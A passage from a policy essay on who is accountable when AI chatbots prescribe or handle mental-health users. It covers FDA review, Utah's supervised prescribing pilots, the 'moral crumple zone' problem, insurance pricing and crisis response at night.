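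In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had authorized. The panel considered what evidence and monitoring a hypothetical chatbot would need if doctors prescribed it to adults with depression. The panel's advice doesn't bind the FDA. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises clinicians.

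The FDA has also not intervened in the states' experiments so far. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signaled it didn't plan to intervene in Utah, where officials had waived rules that stopped AI from handling prescriptions. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She thinks it is still an open question whether one of Utah's systems is a medical device that needed FDA review.

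FDA authorization of a therapy chatbot could make protective action more likely if the agency required a staffed emergency contact as a condition of approval. Without that requirement, authorization makes the product safer on average but leaves nobody responsible for a particular patient on a given night.

### Utah's supervised pilots

Utah has gone furthest in attaching a named clinician to an AI system. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the state's licensing division to suspend a rule for one company, initially for up to 12 months. The resulting pilots give some idea of what supervision involves, though none is a companion app.

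The newest pilot to start, in October 2026, lets an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system can choose only from a list of topical treatments. It can't treat minors, pregnant women or people with severe acne. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports the company's account of the three stages, which matches Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 patients after that, a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage a physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes the later reviews as daily and then a weekly sample.)

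To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A severe adverse event or critical failure puts the system back under full physician review.

Two earlier pilots only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctronic's covers nearly 200 common drugs, and Legion Health's covers antidepressants and similar drugs for patients whose condition is stable.

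| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Renews common prescriptions | Renews some psychiatric prescriptions | Starts topical acne treatment |
| Physician approves beforehand | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
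| Later checks | 5–10% each month | A random sample each month | 10% each month |

Supervision is weakest in the last row. If Nolla's system issued 5,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them were harmful, a 10% sample would include one of the ten on average, with about a 65% chance of including at least one. Sampling is a fair way to discover that the system has a problem, but it does little for patients whose harmful prescriptions fall outside the sample unless they report a side effect. Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous."

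Utah's doctors objected earlier and more strongly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it went live, and urged the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every refill requires clinical judgment because without it a patient might stay on an outdated drug for years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system must pass complex cases to a physician and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. The state kept the pilot going. It can cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

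The early results give some support to the state. According to the state's slides, reviewing clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other, and the system tended to be overcautious. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports the state's finding that reported incidents carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. These are the state's figures about its own project, and rare harms may not show up in a few hundred cases. The board's protest still did some good, because its members now discuss new proposals with the office before approval.

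### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system under human supervision fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots misread the situation. Many people blamed the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

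Utah's physicians look like candidates for this role. Every prescription in the pilots goes out under a physician's license, and the state describes that physician to the public as an accountable practitioner behind every order. But under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the licensing division won't take action against a physician who only serves as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient.

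This largely answers Elish's concern, since the physician can't lose her license over a decision she never saw. But it also means that her name on the label provides much less backing than it seems to. A patient who reads it may assume that she is risking her license on the prescription, when the state has promised not to discipline her for it. The agreement still lets patients sue, so the company is the real guarantor, and putting its name on the label might be more honest.

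A clinician who personally acted as guarantor would need enough time to do the job. Suppose a companion app has 20,000 conversations a night and flags 1% of them. At five minutes each, the 200 flagged conversations would take almost 17 hours to read, so a single supervisor on an eight-hour shift would have to skip about half of them or skim them all. Most would also turn out to be harmless, which would make it hard to stay alert. The company could test for this by adding a few invented emergencies and counting how many she caught.

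She would also need the authority to read the whole conversation, take it over, phone the user, call an ambulance and switch the system off if it kept making the same mistake. Her pay shouldn't depend on how many cases she clears. Moore, the psychologist in the Tarasoff case, had the time and the knowledge, but his superior could overrule him. If a company doesn't give its supervising clinician all these powers, it would be fairer to hold the company's managers responsible.

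### What an insurer would add

An insurer could be a guarantor in two ways. It pays when the company can't, which would have mattered to people with claims against Character Technologies. Its own money is also at risk, so it has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous systems and refuse to cover the worst. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* suggests that a licensing law would make the risk easier for insurers to price by establishing who is liable.

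Utah already requires companies in its clinical pilots to have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, or to insure themselves, before they enroll a patient. When its pilot opened to the public, Doctronic announced that it had a malpractice policy covering its AI system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs. Self-insurance is the weak point, since a company that insures itself can pay claims only if it has enough money. The state could ask for a reserve that the company can't spend on anything else.

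Some insurers are limiting their cover for AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. Such clauses are optional, so we can't tell from them how many companies have lost cover. General liability policies don't usually cover medical treatment, but a company that sells a companion app as an ordinary consumer product may have been relying on one.

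Insurers have good reason to worry about many clinics using the same AI model. If 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance of a claim this year, the insurer can expect about ten claims and would be very unlucky to get 30. If 1,000 clinics all use one model, and there is a 1% chance that a bad update harms a patient at every clinic, the expected number is still ten, but the insurer will get either none or 1,000.

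Whether insurance makes anyone safer depends on how the insurer sets the price. Suppose a companion app with 100,000 users keeps one clinician on duty at all times. It pays for 8,760 hours a year, or about $900,000 at $100 an hour. Suppose also that the app can expect four claims a year without the clinician and one with her, at $500,000 each. The example ignores the insurer's own costs and profit.

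| Yearly cost to the app | Without a clinician on duty | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Premium, if the insurer prices each app by its own risk | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Premium plus the clinician | $2,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Premium, if ten similar apps pay a pooled price and only this one hires | $2,000,000 | $1,850,000 |
| Pooled premium plus the clinician | $2,000,000 | $2,750,000 |

Hiring her saves the app $600,000 under individual pricing but loses it $750,000 under pooled pricing, because the other nine apps get most of the benefit. If all ten hired a clinician, each would be $600,000 better off, but none has a reason to hire first.

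Individual pricing can fail as well, because insurers base premiums on claims, not injuries. If only half as many injured users sued, employing the clinician would save the company $750,000 in premiums, which is less than she costs. The company would then do without her, though just as many people would be getting hurt. This is probably the usual situation, since very few negligently injured patients claim. An insurer could avoid this problem by making a clinician on duty a condition of cover. It would need to pay injured users even if the company broke that condition, then recover the money from the company. Otherwise, users would have no guarantee of payment when the company had been careless.

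### Three o'clock in the morning

At 3 a.m. on a Saturday, a woman opens an app to renew her antidepressant and mentions that she would rather not wake up tomorrow. The app replies, "I'm worried about you," and someone now needs to have a duty to act.

Legion's pilot is the closest real example. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires its system to escalate to a human clinician as soon as it detects suicidality. But TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reports that urgent reviews are supposed to reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. If a working day has eight hours, the deadline is the end of Wednesday. Even if this means only the next working day, she would wait until Monday. Nolla's patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour, which is better, but a woman who says she would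 rather not wake up may not ask for one.

Utah Code requires therapists or crisis workers to be available to answer the state's mental health crisis line 24 hours a day, every day. Their duty is to answer calls, so it begins only if she calls. The app could offer to connect her directly and stay in the conversation until someone picked up.

Human therapy services often can't respond at 3 a.m. either. Lyra Health's *Consent for Therapy*, a form for parents of children seeing its therapists, tells them not to use the service in an emergency and to call 911 or a crisis line instead. But a counselor who is asleep hasn't heard anything or told anyone that she is worried. The app expresses concern at any hour, even though the clinicians who could act on it may work only 40 hours a week.

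| Arrangement | Who answers | What triggers a sanction | Who must act at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | The developer, and the deployer if it needs a license too | A complaint, a failed retest or a pattern of harm | Nobody, unless the license requires staff on duty |
| Device authorization | The manufacturer | Unauthorized sale or a safety problem | Nobody, unless the FDA requires staff on duty |
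| Supervising clinician | The clinician and her employer | Falling below the standard of care | The clinician, if she is on duty and the alert reaches her |
| Insurance | The company, with the insurer paying | A claim, or a breach of the policy's conditions | Nobody, though the price may persuade the company to hire someone |

Only a supervising clinician can pass the test directly, and only while she is available to respond. The other arrangements, such as licences and insurance, are ways of making a company employ her. A licence condition seems the most reliable of these, because it doesn't depend on how many injured people sue. It could require a clinician to read an alert within 15 minutes, phone the user, and send help if the danger is serious and nobody answers.

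The clinician would also have to know whom to phone. Utah's prescribing pilot programs check patients' identities, so a clinician could identify the woman. Someone who confides in a general chatbot may have given it only an email address, so a duty to send help would be hard to fulfil unless the company asked for more information. Asking for it would deter some people from confiding.

Keeping a clinician on duty would cost the app with 100,000 users about 75 cents per user a month. If the app flagged 100 conversations a week and each took half an hour, the clinicians would be busy for 50 of the week's 168 hours. The same service would cost an app with 2,000 users about $37.50 per user a month, or $450 a year. Small companies would need to share a service, or have the app tell the woman plainly that nobody will read her message before Monday and put her through to the crisis line.
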